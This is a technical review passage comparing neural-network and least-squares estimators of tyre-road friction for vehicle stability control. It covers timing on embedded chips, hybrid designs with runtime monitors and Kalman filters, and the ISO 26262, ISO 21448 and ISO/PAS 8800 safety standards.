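In their review, Mobeen and colleagues report that a network imitating moving horizon estimation (MHE) of a battery's state of charge took 0.1145 ms, while an extended Kalman filter took 6.9789 ms. They list the hardware as an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor, and conclude that such networks need much less computation than even simple estimators.

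Another figure in the review casts doubt on this. The network was 20 times faster than the MHE it imitates, so the MHE took about 2.3 ms. This means the MHE was three times as fast as a Kalman filter, even though it optimises over a window of 20 samples and the filter makes only one small update per sample. The gap is probably due to different software for the two methods rather than any property of Kalman filters.

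A Kalman filter on a much weaker chip provides similar evidence. *Adaptive Extended Kalman Filtering for Battery State of Charge Estimation on STM32* (Barros, Peretti and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter written in C for a 64 MHz microcontroller without floating-point hardware. Each update took 6.16 ms, slightly less than the filter on the Jetson Nano, whose clock is more than 20 times as fast. The two filters are not identical, so this comparison is only suggestive. *A virtual sensor fusion approach for state of charge estimation* found the opposite ranking, with the learned estimators slowest, although their running time was negligible compared with the 1 s between battery samples.

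The review's fastest result is 1.6 µs per estimate for an inverted pendulum, on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be configured for one task. Brunello, Sampaio and colleagues, who reported it in *Efficient Hardware Implementation of Nonlinear Moving-horizon State Estimation with Artificial Neural Networks*, calculated the time from 178 clock cycles at 111 MHz rather than measuring it. The same 14-neuron network took 50.6 µs on a Raspberry Pi 3, so the reported 31-fold gain comes from the chip. The paper gives no running time for the optimiser that the network replaces.

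The review also says this network is about as accurate as MHE. In the original paper, the mean squared difference between the network and the optimiser was about 0.45. This measure adds together differences in position and speed, even though their units variously involve metres, radians and seconds. The near-perfect agreement in the paper is between the network on the FPGA and the same network in MATLAB.

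### Times on embedded and automotive hardware

Two more studies timed methods closer to those used in a car. *Characterization of Neural Networks Automatically Mapped on Automotive-grade Microcontrollers* (2021) ran two networks with recurrent layers on three SPC58 chips. In *Incorporating a Deep Neural Network into Moving Horizon Estimation* (2025), Winkler, Shah and colleagues used MHE to estimate the temperatures inside an electric car's motor. They generated the solver's code with acados, an open-source package for embedded optimisation. The table compares both studies' times with those of Cao and colleagues' largest plain network and Barros and colleagues' filter.

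| Method | Processor | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor control network, about 1,600 parameters | Cortex-M33, 128 MHz | 0.26 ms on average |
| Networks with recurrent layers | Automotive SPC58 chips | 3.9 to 11 ms on average |
| Kalman filter for battery charge | STM32, 64 MHz | 6.16 ms |
| MHE for motor temperature | dSPACE test computer, 3.8 GHz | 5.7 ms on average, 28 ms at most |

None of these measured times is an upper bound on worst-case execution time (WCET), but they show that a network can be too slow for real-time control. One of the recurrent networks took 11 ms on the slowest SPC58 chip and would miss a 10 ms deadline.

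If running time is proportional to the number of multiplications, the much simpler friction network would take about 0.84 ms on the Cortex-M33, and four Gauss–Newton steps would take about 0.2 ms. Computation is slower without floating-point hardware. The review by Mobeen and colleagues lists 191 ms for the polymerisation reactor on the Cortex-M0+, a cheap chip that lacks it. If this is the time for the network of about 42,000 weights described earlier, the friction network would take about 23 ms on the same chip, and four Gauss–Newton steps about 5.5 ms.

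Schäfke, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-Based Virtual Wheel-Speed Sensor for Enhanced Low-Velocity State Estimation*, use a recurrent network to improve the wheel-speed signal of a Volkswagen ID.7 at very low speeds. The network needs about 0.2 million floating-point operations per estimate. They calculated, but did not measure, that this would use less than 0.1% of the capacity of a current automotive chip, the AURIX TC3xx, assuming 300 MHz and one operation per cycle. That figure is correct for one estimate per second, but at 50 per second, the rate of their data, the load is about 3% of one core. On the same assumptions, the friction network would use about 0.3% at 100 estimates per second.

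Moving horizon estimation (MHE) for the motor is a much larger problem than a friction fit. It has 18 states, 16 of which are the internal memory of a recurrent network that models the motor. The slowest estimate took 28 ms, five times the average but well within the 100 ms between estimates. Winkler and colleagues acknowledge that their computer is more powerful than the usual control units in cars. On a 300 MHz core, the same estimate would take about 350 ms, based on clock rate alone.

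Winkler and colleagues cap the solver at 20 outer iterations, each with at most 100 inner iterations, which limits an estimate to 2,000 inner iterations. But they don't report how long an estimate takes when it uses all 2,000, and that time could be well above 28 ms.

### Memory and quantisation

The friction network's parameters take up 20 kB as 32-bit floating-point numbers. The window of inputs and the hidden layer need another 600 bytes of working memory. A least-squares fit stores the measured force, the load and the coefficients a, b and c for each of 50 samples, which takes about 1 kB. Its solver's code adds a few kilobytes, and it has no trained weights to store. The network needs more memory, but automotive chips such as the AURIX TC3xx have megabytes of it, so 20 kB is rarely a reason to reject a design.

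Memory matters more for larger networks, so engineers quantise them or prune units that contribute little. Eight-bit weights would reduce the friction network to about 5 kB. On a chip without floating-point hardware, integer arithmetic would probably also bring its running time below 10 ms. MathWorks' *Mercedes-Benz Simulates Hardware Sensors with Deep Neural Networks*, a software vendor's account, describes how the carmaker quantised a recurrent network that estimates piston pressure so that it fitted an ECU's memory and time limits.

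The saving in time depends on the chip. In *OpTC*, Heidorn, Hannig and colleagues (2024) present a tool that prunes networks for AURIX chips and converts them to plain C. They note that these chips have floating-point hardware, which remains useful for functions such as tanh. Plain C also saves the memory and time that some other tools spend on running an interpreter on the chip. The later version (*OpTC*, Heidorn, Hannig and colleagues, 2026) adds quantisation and predicts memory use and execution time without a test on the chip. These predictions help engineers choose between designs, but they are not WCET bounds.

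Low precision does not suit every network. Brunello and colleagues used 64-bit numbers for their pendulum estimator because fewer bits caused large errors. Compression can also invalidate a proof, as rounding did for the certified observers. Cao and colleagues argue that it can invalidate statistical guarantees too, so they train small networks from the start instead of shrinking large ones.

### Proven iteration limits

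Most proofs of how many iterations a solver needs to find the minimum concern convex quadratic programs (QPs), which minimise a bowl-shaped quadratic function under linear constraints. MHE takes this form if the model is linear and the objective is a sum of squares.

The simplest case is a QP in which each variable has only an upper and a lower bound. For this class, Wu, Che and colleagues (2025) prove a limit that grows with the square root of the number of variables in *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP*. The limit does not depend on the data, so engineers can calculate it before the car is built. The method is five times as fast as the group's earlier one, which had the same kind of limit but was slower than the usual alternative, a heuristic by Mehrotra that is not guaranteed to converge.

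*EIQP* (2025) presents a solver with a certified execution time for quadratic programs with general linear constraints. The solver also detects when no solution exists. According to *Time-Certified and Efficient NMPC via Koopman Operator*, the certification makes the solver notably slower in practice.

Running time is harder to bound in advance for nonlinear problems, because a typical solver replaces the problem with a series of quadratic programs whose data change with every new measurement. The Koopman method instead approximates the nonlinear system by a linear one with more variables. The bound on running time then applies to the approximate problem, and the approximation error remains.

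The brush-model fit is nonlinear and not convex, so none of these limits covers it. But with only one unknown, the software can try values across the plausible range. Computing the sum of squares for one value of μ takes about 200 multiply-adds. Trying 19 values from 0.1 to 1.0 takes 3,800, and two Gauss–Newton steps from the best one bring the total to 4,400, fewer than the network needs. The number of operations is fixed, and a sudden change of road surface cannot slow the search because it does not start from the previous estimate. However, the method scales poorly with the number of unknowns. Trying 19 values for each of two unknowns takes about 72,000 operations, or 12 ms at the Cortex-M33's rate.

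When the slip angles are known, a single Gauss–Newton step is enough to find the grip coefficient in the sine tyre model that Ngoune and colleagues use.

### Speed as a reason to choose a network

Speed is no longer a good reason to prefer a network for a friction fit with one or two unknowns. A solver written for the problem does less arithmetic than the network, and fixing its number of steps makes its running time about as predictable. The speed argument for networks may have looked stronger in 2019 because the published times came from desktop software.

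A more complex tyre model narrows the gap but does not reverse the conclusion. The Magic Formula contains three trigonometric functions. Judging from Cao and colleagues' smallest networks, one tanh takes about 300 cycles on the Cortex-M33. If the trigonometric functions take about as long, a step with 50 samples would take roughly 0.4 ms, and four steps would fit easily into 10 ms.

Neural-network and nonlinear least-squares estimators need the same slip angles and tyre forces as inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues compute the forces with a chain of Kalman filters, which could well take longer to run than either friction estimator.

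Speed is still a good reason to use a neural network when the optimisation problem is large. Replacing an 18-state MHE with a network could free most of a processor's time, and if the chip cannot run the optimiser within the deadline, a network may be the only way to get similar estimates.

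## Designs that combine a network with a model or a check

A network can supplement the physical model instead of replacing it. It can give the least-squares solver a starting value, feed a Kalman filter, or produce an estimate that a tyre model then checks. How much of the model's guarantee still holds depends on which of these roles the network has.

### A network that starts the solver

Gauss–Newton can fail when it starts from a poor initial value. A network can turn the measurements into a rough estimate, and the solver then iterates from there as usual. Zamzam, Fu and Sidiropoulos (2018), in *Data-Driven Learning-Based Optimization for Distribution System State Estimation*, tested this on a simulated power grid, using least squares to estimate the voltages from a few meters and forecasts of consumption.

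The training penalty for each example is max(error² − ε², 0), so any output within ε of the truth incurs no penalty. With ε = 0.5, the solver needed 5.7 iterations on average, compared with 7.0 with an ordinary squared error. In 1,000 simulated cases, the solver always converged from the learned start and took 347 ms, whereas from a conventional start it failed 28 times and took 2,468 ms.

The advantage depends on the grid staying roughly as it was in training. After one modest rewiring, estimation took 2,339 ms with the network and 3,696 ms without it. After large changes, a simple starting point based on the few direct voltage measurements worked better than the network's. In all these tests, the solver had the correct model of the new grid. A solver estimating friction would seldom have such an accurate model of a worn tyre.

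A better starting point affects whether and how fast the solver converges, but it does not move the minimum, so a fit that assumes too stiff a tyre still returns the wrong μ. The solver can still converge from quite an inaccurate start. For the brush model at low slip, each full Gauss–Newton step roughly squares the relative error, so the solver converges from any start between zero and twice the fitted value. On ice with μ = 0.3, a start of 0.4 gives successive estimates of 0.267, 0.296 and 0.300. A certified error bound of 0.25 on the network's estimate would be enough to prove convergence in this case, though it would be nearly useless for a network on its own. With only one unknown, fitting 1/μ or searching a grid is simpler. Learned starts look more useful for larger problems, such as Ahn's fit with 40 unknown slip angles.

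### A network inside a filter

A Kalman filter predicts the next measurement from a model, then corrects its estimate by a gain times the prediction error. The gain depends on two assumed noise levels, Q for the model and R for the measurement. A network can supply the measurement, the noise levels or the gain.

Vargas-Meléndez, Boada and colleagues (2016), in *A Sensor Fusion Method Based on an Integrated Neural Network*, use a network with 15 hidden units to estimate a van's roll angle (how far the body leans sideways). They feed this estimate as a measurement into a filter with a linear roll model. In a real Mercedes Sprinter, adding the filter cut the network's largest error in a double lane change at 50 km/h from 2.6° to 1.7°. At 70 km/h it raised the largest error from 1.6° to 1.8°, although the overall error fell.

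If the noise levels are fixed and the network does not receive the filter's output, the filter stays stable, because the network's error acts like sensor noise. But the filter cannot remove a constant error in the network's output. Suppose the filter models μ as constant and moves 5% of the way towards the network's output at each sample. An initial error in the filter's estimate then halves about every 14 samples, but if the network keeps outputting 0.75 on ice, the estimate converges to 0.75.

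Sieberg and Schramm (2022), in *Ensuring the Reliability of Virtual Sensors Based on Artificial Intelligence*, make the filter rely less on the network in unfamiliar situations. They divide the network's input space into cells and count the training samples in each. The count in the current cell, divided by the highest count in any cell, gives a confidence τ between 0 and 1. The filter uses

Q = τQ_N and R = (1 − τ)R_N

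where Q_N and R_N are fixed. At τ = 0 it follows the physical model.

In simulation, a car circled at 90 km/h with a controller that used the estimated roll angle. The steering sensor drifted by 3.5° per second, jumped by 165° or failed completely. Each time, the confidence fell to zero and the physical model took over, unaffected by the fault because it does not use the steering sensor. On a simulated lap of the Hockenheimring, the root-mean-square error was 0.0093 rad for the network, 0.0056 rad for the physical model and 0.0047 rad for the combination.

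Counting training samples would be a poor way to set the network's confidence in a friction estimate. Most driving is nearly straight, so the cell for straight driving would probably have the highest count and a confidence of 1. R would then be zero, and the filter would treat the network's output as exact in the very conditions where the data contain no information about μ.

The sideslip network of Kalyanasundaram and colleagues also outputs its uncertainty, and in their simplest rule a vehicle model contributes to the estimate when that uncertainty exceeds a threshold. This rule reduced the largest error from 8.23° for the network alone to 2.38°, and a small second network that learned to combine the estimates reduced it to 1.79°. Some of this improvement comes from correcting a weakness in their own network, since four other networks in the comparison had largest errors of 3.0° to 4.2°.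 In hard cornering above 20 km/h, the threshold rule raised the average error from 0.20° to 0.34° because the simple vehicle models are least accurate there.

KalmanNet, a design by Revach and colleagues, replaces the Kalman filter's gain calculation with a recurrent network. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original version tracked other road users unstably on automotive radar data and was less accurate than conventional filters. The paper's improved version had roughly half the position error of an unscented Kalman filter on one dataset, but the researchers had not tuned that filter intensively. The improved version's error bars were too narrow: a range that should contain 90% of the normalised position errors contained about 60%. The conventional filters did worse, with 33% to 45%. *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025)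 also reports that its learned error estimates do not always match the actual errors.

A learned gain can make a filter unstable. When a filter estimates a single constant, each update multiplies the error by 1 − Kh, where K is the gain and h is the slope of the predicted measurement with respect to the unknown. The error shrinks only if Kh lies between 0 and 2. *Unscented KalmanNet* (2026) adds a learned correction to the conventional gain and caps each entry of that correction. If h = 1 and the conventional gain is 0.2, any cap below 0.2 keeps this simple filter stable. With several states, capping the entries is not enough to prove stability.

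If a network also predicts the measurement, both the size and the slope of its error matter, as with the residual-corrected KKL observer. *Geometry Induced Contraction Degradation and Stabilization of Learning Enabled Observers* (2026) presents a method that searches for gains that restore contraction. If none exist, the method keeps the original gain and reports that no certificate is available. *Unsupervised Physics-Informed Neural Network-based Nonlinear Observer design for autonomous systems* (2024) proves an error bound for a learned gain. The bound depends on the network's approximation error and the sensor noise. Faster contraction tightens the bound but makes a suitable gain harder to find.

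Moving horizon estimation (MHE) has weights instead of a gain. *Neural Moving Horizon Estimation for Robust Flight Control* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) presents NeuroMHE, in which a network sets these weights according to a drone's flight state. Training differentiates the optimality conditions of the MHE problem to find how each weight affects the estimate, then adjusts the network to reduce the drone's tracking error. Training doesn't need the true values of the estimated forces. That would be an advantage for estimating friction, because its true value is hard to measure.

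In an experiment, one drone hovered in the downwash of another. NeuroMHE estimated the vertical force with an error of 0.60 N, against 1.09 N for an MHE with fixed weights. According to Mobeen and colleagues, an estimate took 1.83 ms on a desktop processor, but the drone's own computer produced only about 25 estimates per second.

NeuroMHE has no stability proof, but *Outlier-Robust Nonlinear Moving Horizon Estimation using Adaptive Loss Functions* (2026) suggests what one would need. The MHE in that paper adapts its loss function to the data and remains robustly stable if the system is detectable and the cost functions are continuous and stay within fixed bounds. A natural first step for NeuroMHE would be to limit the network's weights to a fixed positive range. *Learning-based data-enabled moving horizon estimation with application to membrane-based biological wastewater treatment* (2026)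 also assumes detectability in its stability analysis of MHE with a learned model, but a car on a straight road does not meet that condition for μ.

### An observer that assists least squares

An observer can assist a least-squares fit without a network. In the combination that Ahn simulated, the observer supplies the slip angles and the fit estimates only μ. The observer of Ahn, Peng and Tseng estimates both the front slip angle and μ, and corrects them using the measured lateral acceleration and self-aligning moment. The observer's estimate of μ could also serve as a starting value or a fallback for the fit. The suboptimal MHE scheme of Schiller, Wu and Müller uses an observer in this way, and its proof requires the observer to be stable.

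Ahn and colleagues check stability by linearising the observer's error equations and requiring eigenvalues with negative real parts, which assumes that conditions change slowly. They tried both adaptive and fixed gains. Adaptive gains depend on the current estimates, so they may be wrong just after the car reaches ice. Fixed gains avoid this problem, but the observer becomes unstable in severe understeer, when the front tyres slide completely while the rear tyres still grip, and stability control is meant to correct that condition. The fixed-gain observer can also become unstable near zero slip, but the software can switch it off there.

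Information flows only from the observer to the fit, so a failed fit cannot disturb the observer, but errors in the slip angle do affect the fit. For the earlier example tyre (C = 60,000 N/rad, F_z = 4,000 N) on a road with μ = 0.5, a slip angle that is 10% too small makes a force-only fit return μ = 0.67 at tan α = 0.03 and μ = 0.51 at tan α = 0.08.

### Checking the network against the tyre

A monitor lets the network run on its own and steps in only when its estimate contradicts the tyre model. For friction it could work like this:

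1. Insert the network's μ into the brush model and compute the force for each of the last 50 samples.
2. Subtract the measured forces and average the differences.
3. If the average exceeds a threshold in either direction, replace the network's μ with a conservative value such as 0.3.

The threshold has to allow for errors from sources other than the network. With 100 N of independent noise per reading, the average has a standard deviation of 14 N. A 5% error in stiffness can shift the force by up to 91 N on a dry road. A threshold of 150 N covers that shift and leaves about four standard deviations for noise.

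Suppose the network outputs 0.75 on ice with μ = 0.3. The last column gives the highest estimate that would pass the check, ignoring noise and stiffness errors.

| tan α | Measured force | Force predicted with μ = 0.75 | Difference | Highest estimate accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 506 N | 561 N | 55 N | no limit |
| 0.02 | 844 N | 1,047 N | 203 N | 0.55 |
| 0.04 | 1,156 N | 1,817 N | 661 N | 0.36 |
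| 0.08 | 1,200 N | 2,695 N | 1,495 N | 0.34 |

At tan α = 0.08, the monitor would detect the error within six samples of the car reaching the ice. At 0.02 it would need 38 samples, because older data dilute the average. At 0.01 it would pass any overestimate of μ, since the predicted force would be only 600 N even if μ were infinite.

Lowering the threshold at low slip would not help much, because at tan α = 0.005 the ice produces a difference of 14 N, and a 5% softer tyre would produce the same difference on a road where 0.75 is correct. The monitor should therefore have a third result, "cannot tell", for windows in which any overestimate would pass the check. The designer then has to decide whether the vehicle should drive cautiously on every straight road or rely on an unchecked estimate.

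The monitor can also fail at high slip if it shares a faulty input with the network. Suppose the car is on ice at tan α = 0.08, but the slip-angle observer outputs 0.025. The measured 1,200 N then fits μ = 0.58, so a network that has learned the tyre curve correctly would output that value and the monitor would detect no discrepancy. Sieberg and Schramm's fallback kept working during the steering faults because it used a different sensor.

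The monitor also cannot distinguish an error in the network from an error in the tyre model. It may reject a correct estimate if the network has learned something the brush model omits. Where the model is reliable and the slip is high, a least-squares fit would give a good estimate without the network.

### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

Software can attach an interval to the network's estimate and give the controller the lower end, rather than accepting or rejecting the estimate. Conformal prediction, a general method for choosing the interval's width, works with any network and needs no tyre model.

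Suppose engineers know the true μ on 99 calibration drives that they did not use for training. They record the network's largest error on each drive and sort the 99 values. They then use the 90th smallest as the margin on either side of the network's estimate. The resulting interval has at least a 90% probability of containing the true μ throughout a new drive.

The proof requires the 100 drives to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, so the new drive's largest error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Calibrating in summer and driving in winter breaks this assumption, as does fitting new tyres after calibration.

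Calibrating on windows instead of whole drives would give far more data. But overlapping windows are not exchangeable, because each window resembles the one before it much more than it resembles a random window from the calibration set.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all conditions. If 5% of windows come from icy roads, intervals that cover 95% of the other windows and none of the icy ones still reach 90% overall. Calibrating separately for each slip level is more practical than for each road type, because the software has an estimate of the slip but no information about the road type. At low slip, an interval with the stated coverage would span most of the range from ice to dry asphalt.

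Adaptive versions of conformal prediction widen the interval after a miss and narrow it after a success. They can achieve the intended long-run coverage without exchangeable data, but only if the software receives the true value soon after each prediction. A car can determine the friction coefficient μ only when its tyres slip. Even if the long-run coverage is correct, the misses can still cluster in the first icy bends of winter.

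### When switching causes trouble

Switching to and from a fallback can destabilise the controller, even if both modes are stable. For example, a system might have two error variables, x and y. Each step replaces (x, y) with (2y, 0) in mode A and with (0, 2x) in mode B. Either mode alone brings both errors to zero within two steps. But starting from (0, 1) and alternating between the modes, with A first, gives (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and the error grows without limit.

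The friction monitor could cause a similar oscillation. On ice at tan α = 0.04, it rejects the network's friction estimate of 0.75 and switches to 0.3. The controller then requests less force, and the slip falls to 0.01. At that slip, 0.75 passes the check, so the monitor restores it, the controller requests more force and the cycle repeats. Sieberg and Schramm's simulated controller handled all three sensor faults, but they do not prove that it always would. The separation theorem of Gokhale and colleagues covers one fixed observer and controller, so it does not prove this either.

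The simplest remedy is to set stricter conditions for returning to the network's estimate than for leaving it. The monitor could restore the estimate only after a window in which there was enough slip to test it and the difference was well below the alarm threshold. Software can also let μ drop immediately but limit how fast it rises. With a limit of 0.1 per second, μ takes 4.5 s to rise from 0.3 back to 0.75.

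Engineers can prove that any switching pattern is safe by finding a single Lyapunov function that decreases in both modes. If they cannot find one, they can set a minimum time between switches. Suppose each mode has its own Lyapunov function that falls by 2% per sample, and changing from one function to the other can triple the value. Each mode must then last at least 55 samples, or 0.55 s. Waiting that long before entering the fallback would be dangerous on ice. If the software may enter it immediately, the time spent there must offset both changes, a factor of nine, and so must last at least 109 samples. A false alarm would therefore limit the car to the conservative friction value for at least 1.1 s, possibly during an evasive manoeuvre on a dry road.

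## What safety standards require and what production use shows

Before an estimate may influence braking or steering, the manufacturer must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers present this argument in an assurance case, which links each safety claim to its evidence. International standards describe how to build the argument, but the manufacturer chooses the estimator and sets the largest tolerable error in μ.

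The three most important ISO documents for cars are ISO 26262, which covers faults; ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs without a fault; and ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence. ISO sells the full texts and offers little for free beyond the scope statements and, for ISO/PAS 8800, the contents list and introduction. For most clauses, only the titles or outside summaries are public.

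### Faults, and correct software that gives wrong answers

Under ISO 26262, the manufacturer starts with a hazard analysis, rating how severe an accident could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how hard it would be for the driver to prevent it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. Below A, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. A common shorthand for ISO's table is to add the three ratings, with severity scored from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 to 3. A total of 7 gives ASIL A and a total of 10 gives ASIL D.

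Suppose a car is on ice and its stability control acts on a friction estimate that is too high. Severity and controllability might both rate 3. If the car spends less than 1% of its driving time on ice, exposure rates 2 and the total of 8 gives ASIL B. In a region with longer winters, exposure would rate 3 and the result would be ASIL C.

The software part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), covers safety requirements, architecture, unit verification, integration and tests of the embedded software. These steps should catch a typical fault in a plain Gauss–Newton solver. On a straight road every derivative r′ is zero, so the step formula divides zero by zero. Many processors then return "not a number", a special value that spreads to every calculation that uses it. A solver that starts each search from its previous estimate may never recover. An engineer can find the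 fault by reading the formula or by running one test with zero slip.

ISO 26262 does not cover a system's nominal performance. Code that meets its specification can still give a wrong μ, for example because the tyre is softer than the model assumes or the training data contained too little ice. Such errors are functional insufficiencies, which ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses.

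ISO 21448 does not obviously apply to stability control. The standard covers functions whose safety depends on awareness of the surroundings, derived from complex sensors and algorithms. ISO does not intend it for existing systems with well-established verification methods, and gives dynamic stability control as an example. But the methods for verifying a learned friction estimator are not well established, so a manufacturer that claimed this exemption would have to explain why tests designed for the old estimator are adequate for the new one.

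ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 for their insufficiencies. It also applies where ISO 21448 does not, for example to an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. According to its introduction, AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements on the process or the product, so the document concentrates on how to build an assurance argument for each project. It leaves the hazard analysis to the other two standards. For some AI technologies, ISO 26262 alone is sufficient.

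### Classifying the two estimators

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report for all industries, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no adequate methods were known in 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) has the identical text.

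Nonlinear least squares with the brush model fits Class I, although many engineers would not call it AI. The report places a model in this class when engineers set its parameters by hand to reflect their knowledge of the application. The brush model's stiffness and load have a physical meaning, and a reviewer can compare them with tyre tests.

The friction network of Ribeiro and colleagues, which has 5,101 trained parameters, belongs in Class II at best. A trained model can move to Class I if engineers can extract and verify what it has learned. The two-neuron estimator used earlier to explain verification would probably qualify for Class I, because engineers can plot its complete input-output curve.

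A second scale describes how the technology is used. The highest level, A1, applies when AI in a safety-related system can make automated decisions. A network whose μ estimate directly changes the brake force would be at this level. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D it is completely isolated from the safety function. The scale allows learning during operation only at level D, so the tyre model of Jeon and colleagues, which adjusts its weights while the car drives, could not directly influence the brakes.

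A least-squares estimator also computes a new μ at every sample, but its tyre model and objective stay fixed, so updating μ looks more like normal operation than learning. The distinction is weaker if the software also fits the stiffness and stores it from one trip to the next.

### Documents under revision

ISO lists all three road-vehicle documents as due for revision. The third edition of ISO 26262 is well advanced. A 12-week ballot on the draft of its hardware part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5*, opened on 14 October 2026. A draft of the software part also exists, and its scope still excludes nominal performance. The certification company UL wrote in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new edition would adapt the software part to machine learning, and did not expect publication before 2027.

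ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025. On 10 February 2026, it also marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision and registered two new projects under the same title, one for definitions and concepts and one for general requirements (ISO, 2026).

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is still listed as current. Its likely successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, covers the same three subjects: AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI as a development tool. The main change is that Part 1, which DIN lists as its *Artificial intelligence* project, will contain requirements, whereas TR 5469 only gives information. Part 1 was still in preparation in May 2026. The comment period for the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a collection of examples, closed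 on 11 April 2026.

### What each argument rests on

The table shows how a manufacturer might apply these documents to the two estimators.

| What to show | Least squares | Network |
|---|---|---|
| The code matches its specification | Review and tests of the solver | Review and tests of the code that runs the network |
| The estimate arrives on time | Iteration cap and timing analysis | Fixed operation count and timing analysis |
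| The estimate is good enough | Error limits from the tyre model, then tests on real tyres | Data coverage, robustness evidence and tests |
| It stays good enough after sale | Tyres remain within the assumed tolerance | Frozen weights, and monitoring for unfamiliar inputs |

Both arguments need a measurable requirement. Suppose the estimate may exceed the true μ by at most 0.1. The brush model then gives the slip a least-squares fit needs to meet this limit for the example tyre used throughout (C = 60,000 N/rad, F_z = 4,000 N). The table is for a road with μ = 0.5, a tyre 5% stiffer than the fit assumes, and no noise or load errors.

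| tan α | Estimated μ |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 0.02 | 0.61 |
| 0.04 | 0.53 |

The fit needs more slip on roads with more grip. If the software caps its estimate at 1.0, the most demanding case is μ = 0.9, where the fit meets the requirement only above tan α = 0.054, or about 3.1 degrees. That is three times the threshold at which Ribeiro and colleagues start their estimators. Below 3.1 degrees, the software has to mark the estimate as invalid.

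The requirement also has to include a delay. When μ drops from 1.0 to 0.3 at tan α = 0.08, a half-second window still contains 30 dry-road samples 0.2 s later, and the best-fit μ is 0.62. The estimate comes within 0.1 of the true value only after 0.40 s, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 11 m. The designer would have to accept this delay or shorten the window.

These calculations take minutes because the equations are readable. A test engineer can use them to identify which tests matter most, then check whether the measured errors are of the predicted size. The tests are still necessary because a real tyre may behave differently from the brush model.

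None of the scope statements exempts optimisers from verification. An iteration cap limits only the running time. For least squares, the manufacturer could prove convergence over the permitted range or search a fixed grid of μ values. It could also specify what the software outputs when the solver stops early.

In machine learning, "validation" often means checking that training has converged. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, training must converge before testing, but convergence does not guarantee the quality of the product. For example, a network can minimize its training error and still be dangerous on ice.

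### Where testing is enough for a network

TR 5469 sets out four questions about the data:

1. Does every dangerous scenario in the hazard analysis have corresponding data?
2. Do the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk?
3. Are the data for each situation large and diverse enough?
4. Do the results stay stable under variations that should not change the answer?

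The published friction network would not pass because its two comparison runs included no road with μ below 0.6. It was therefore not tested on ice, the condition most likely to appear in the hazard analysis. The report also recommends keeping training and test data independent, if necessary by having a separate team do the testing. Randomly selecting test data from overlapping windows of the same drives would not make it independent of the training data.

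Testing every combination of conditions is impractical even for a short list. Five values each for tyre type, wear, pressure, temperature, load and road surface give 15,625 combinations. Changing one property at a time from a standard case takes 25 tests, but works only if the effect of each property does not depend on the others. In friction estimation, some effects do. For example, a stiffness error matters much more at low slip, so the tests have to vary stiffness and slip together.

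The report therefore describes testing as necessary but incomplete, and combines it with analysis. Engineers have to trace each hazard to a part of the dataset, check that part for bias and examine the development process. They can simulate many scenarios, and use physical tests to check the simulator and find conditions nobody had anticipated. According to the report, accuracy is not enough on its own, because a single figure can hide the errors that matter for safety.

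Robustness evidence can come from neural-network verification or from statistics. The report describes numerically evaluating a safe radius around an input as an emerging discipline. A draft standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), covers statistical methods for assessing neural networks' robustness. The report also favours smaller networks where they meet the other objectives, because large ones can be too sensitive.

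A fix to a neural network is harder to justify than a fix to an equation. If engineers add icy drives to the training data to correct an error on ice, the new weights may also change the estimates on wet roads. According to TR 5469, engineers therefore cannot test each risk reduction separately. Test results from before the retraining no longer describe the product, and ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate subclause titled "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment". Changing the stiffness in a least-squares fit also affects every estimate, but engineers can calculate the size of each change from the tyre formula.

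If its weights are frozen, the network in the car stays the same as the one tested, but the conditions it operates in change. Tyres wear, seasons change and owners fit tyres that did not exist during training. The manufacturer therefore needs runtime checks and field data. A runtime monitor can reduce how much the manufacturer has to prove about the network, provided the monitor does not depend on the same faulty slip angle.

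### A learned road-surface detector at Porsche

Porsche and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS worked through such an argument for a real chassis function. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues) describes a detector that uses microphones in the wheel housings to decide whether the road is dry. Chassis and powertrain controllers use the result to adapt to the available grip, for example by adjusting the suspension or the spoiler.

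The detector is trained on recorded tyre noise, but it isn't a neural network. Training extracts features from the recordings and produces a typical pattern, or prototype, for each class. A fitted polynomial then adapts the dry prototype to the current situation. The software reports "dry" only if the measured sound lies within a set distance of the adapted prototype, and everything else counts as "not dry". An unfamiliar sound is therefore usually classed as "not dry", which is the cautious answer, whereas an ordinary neural network for estimating friction outputs a value of μ for any input.

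An earlier version needed only QM because limits in the vehicle function kept a wrong classification from doing much harm. The developers then wanted to loosen those limits to get more benefit from the detector. This moved more of the safety burden onto the detector and led to an ASIL B requirement that it not report "dry" on a road that is not dry. No safety requirement covered the opposite error, reporting a dry road as not dry, because it only makes the controllers more cautious.

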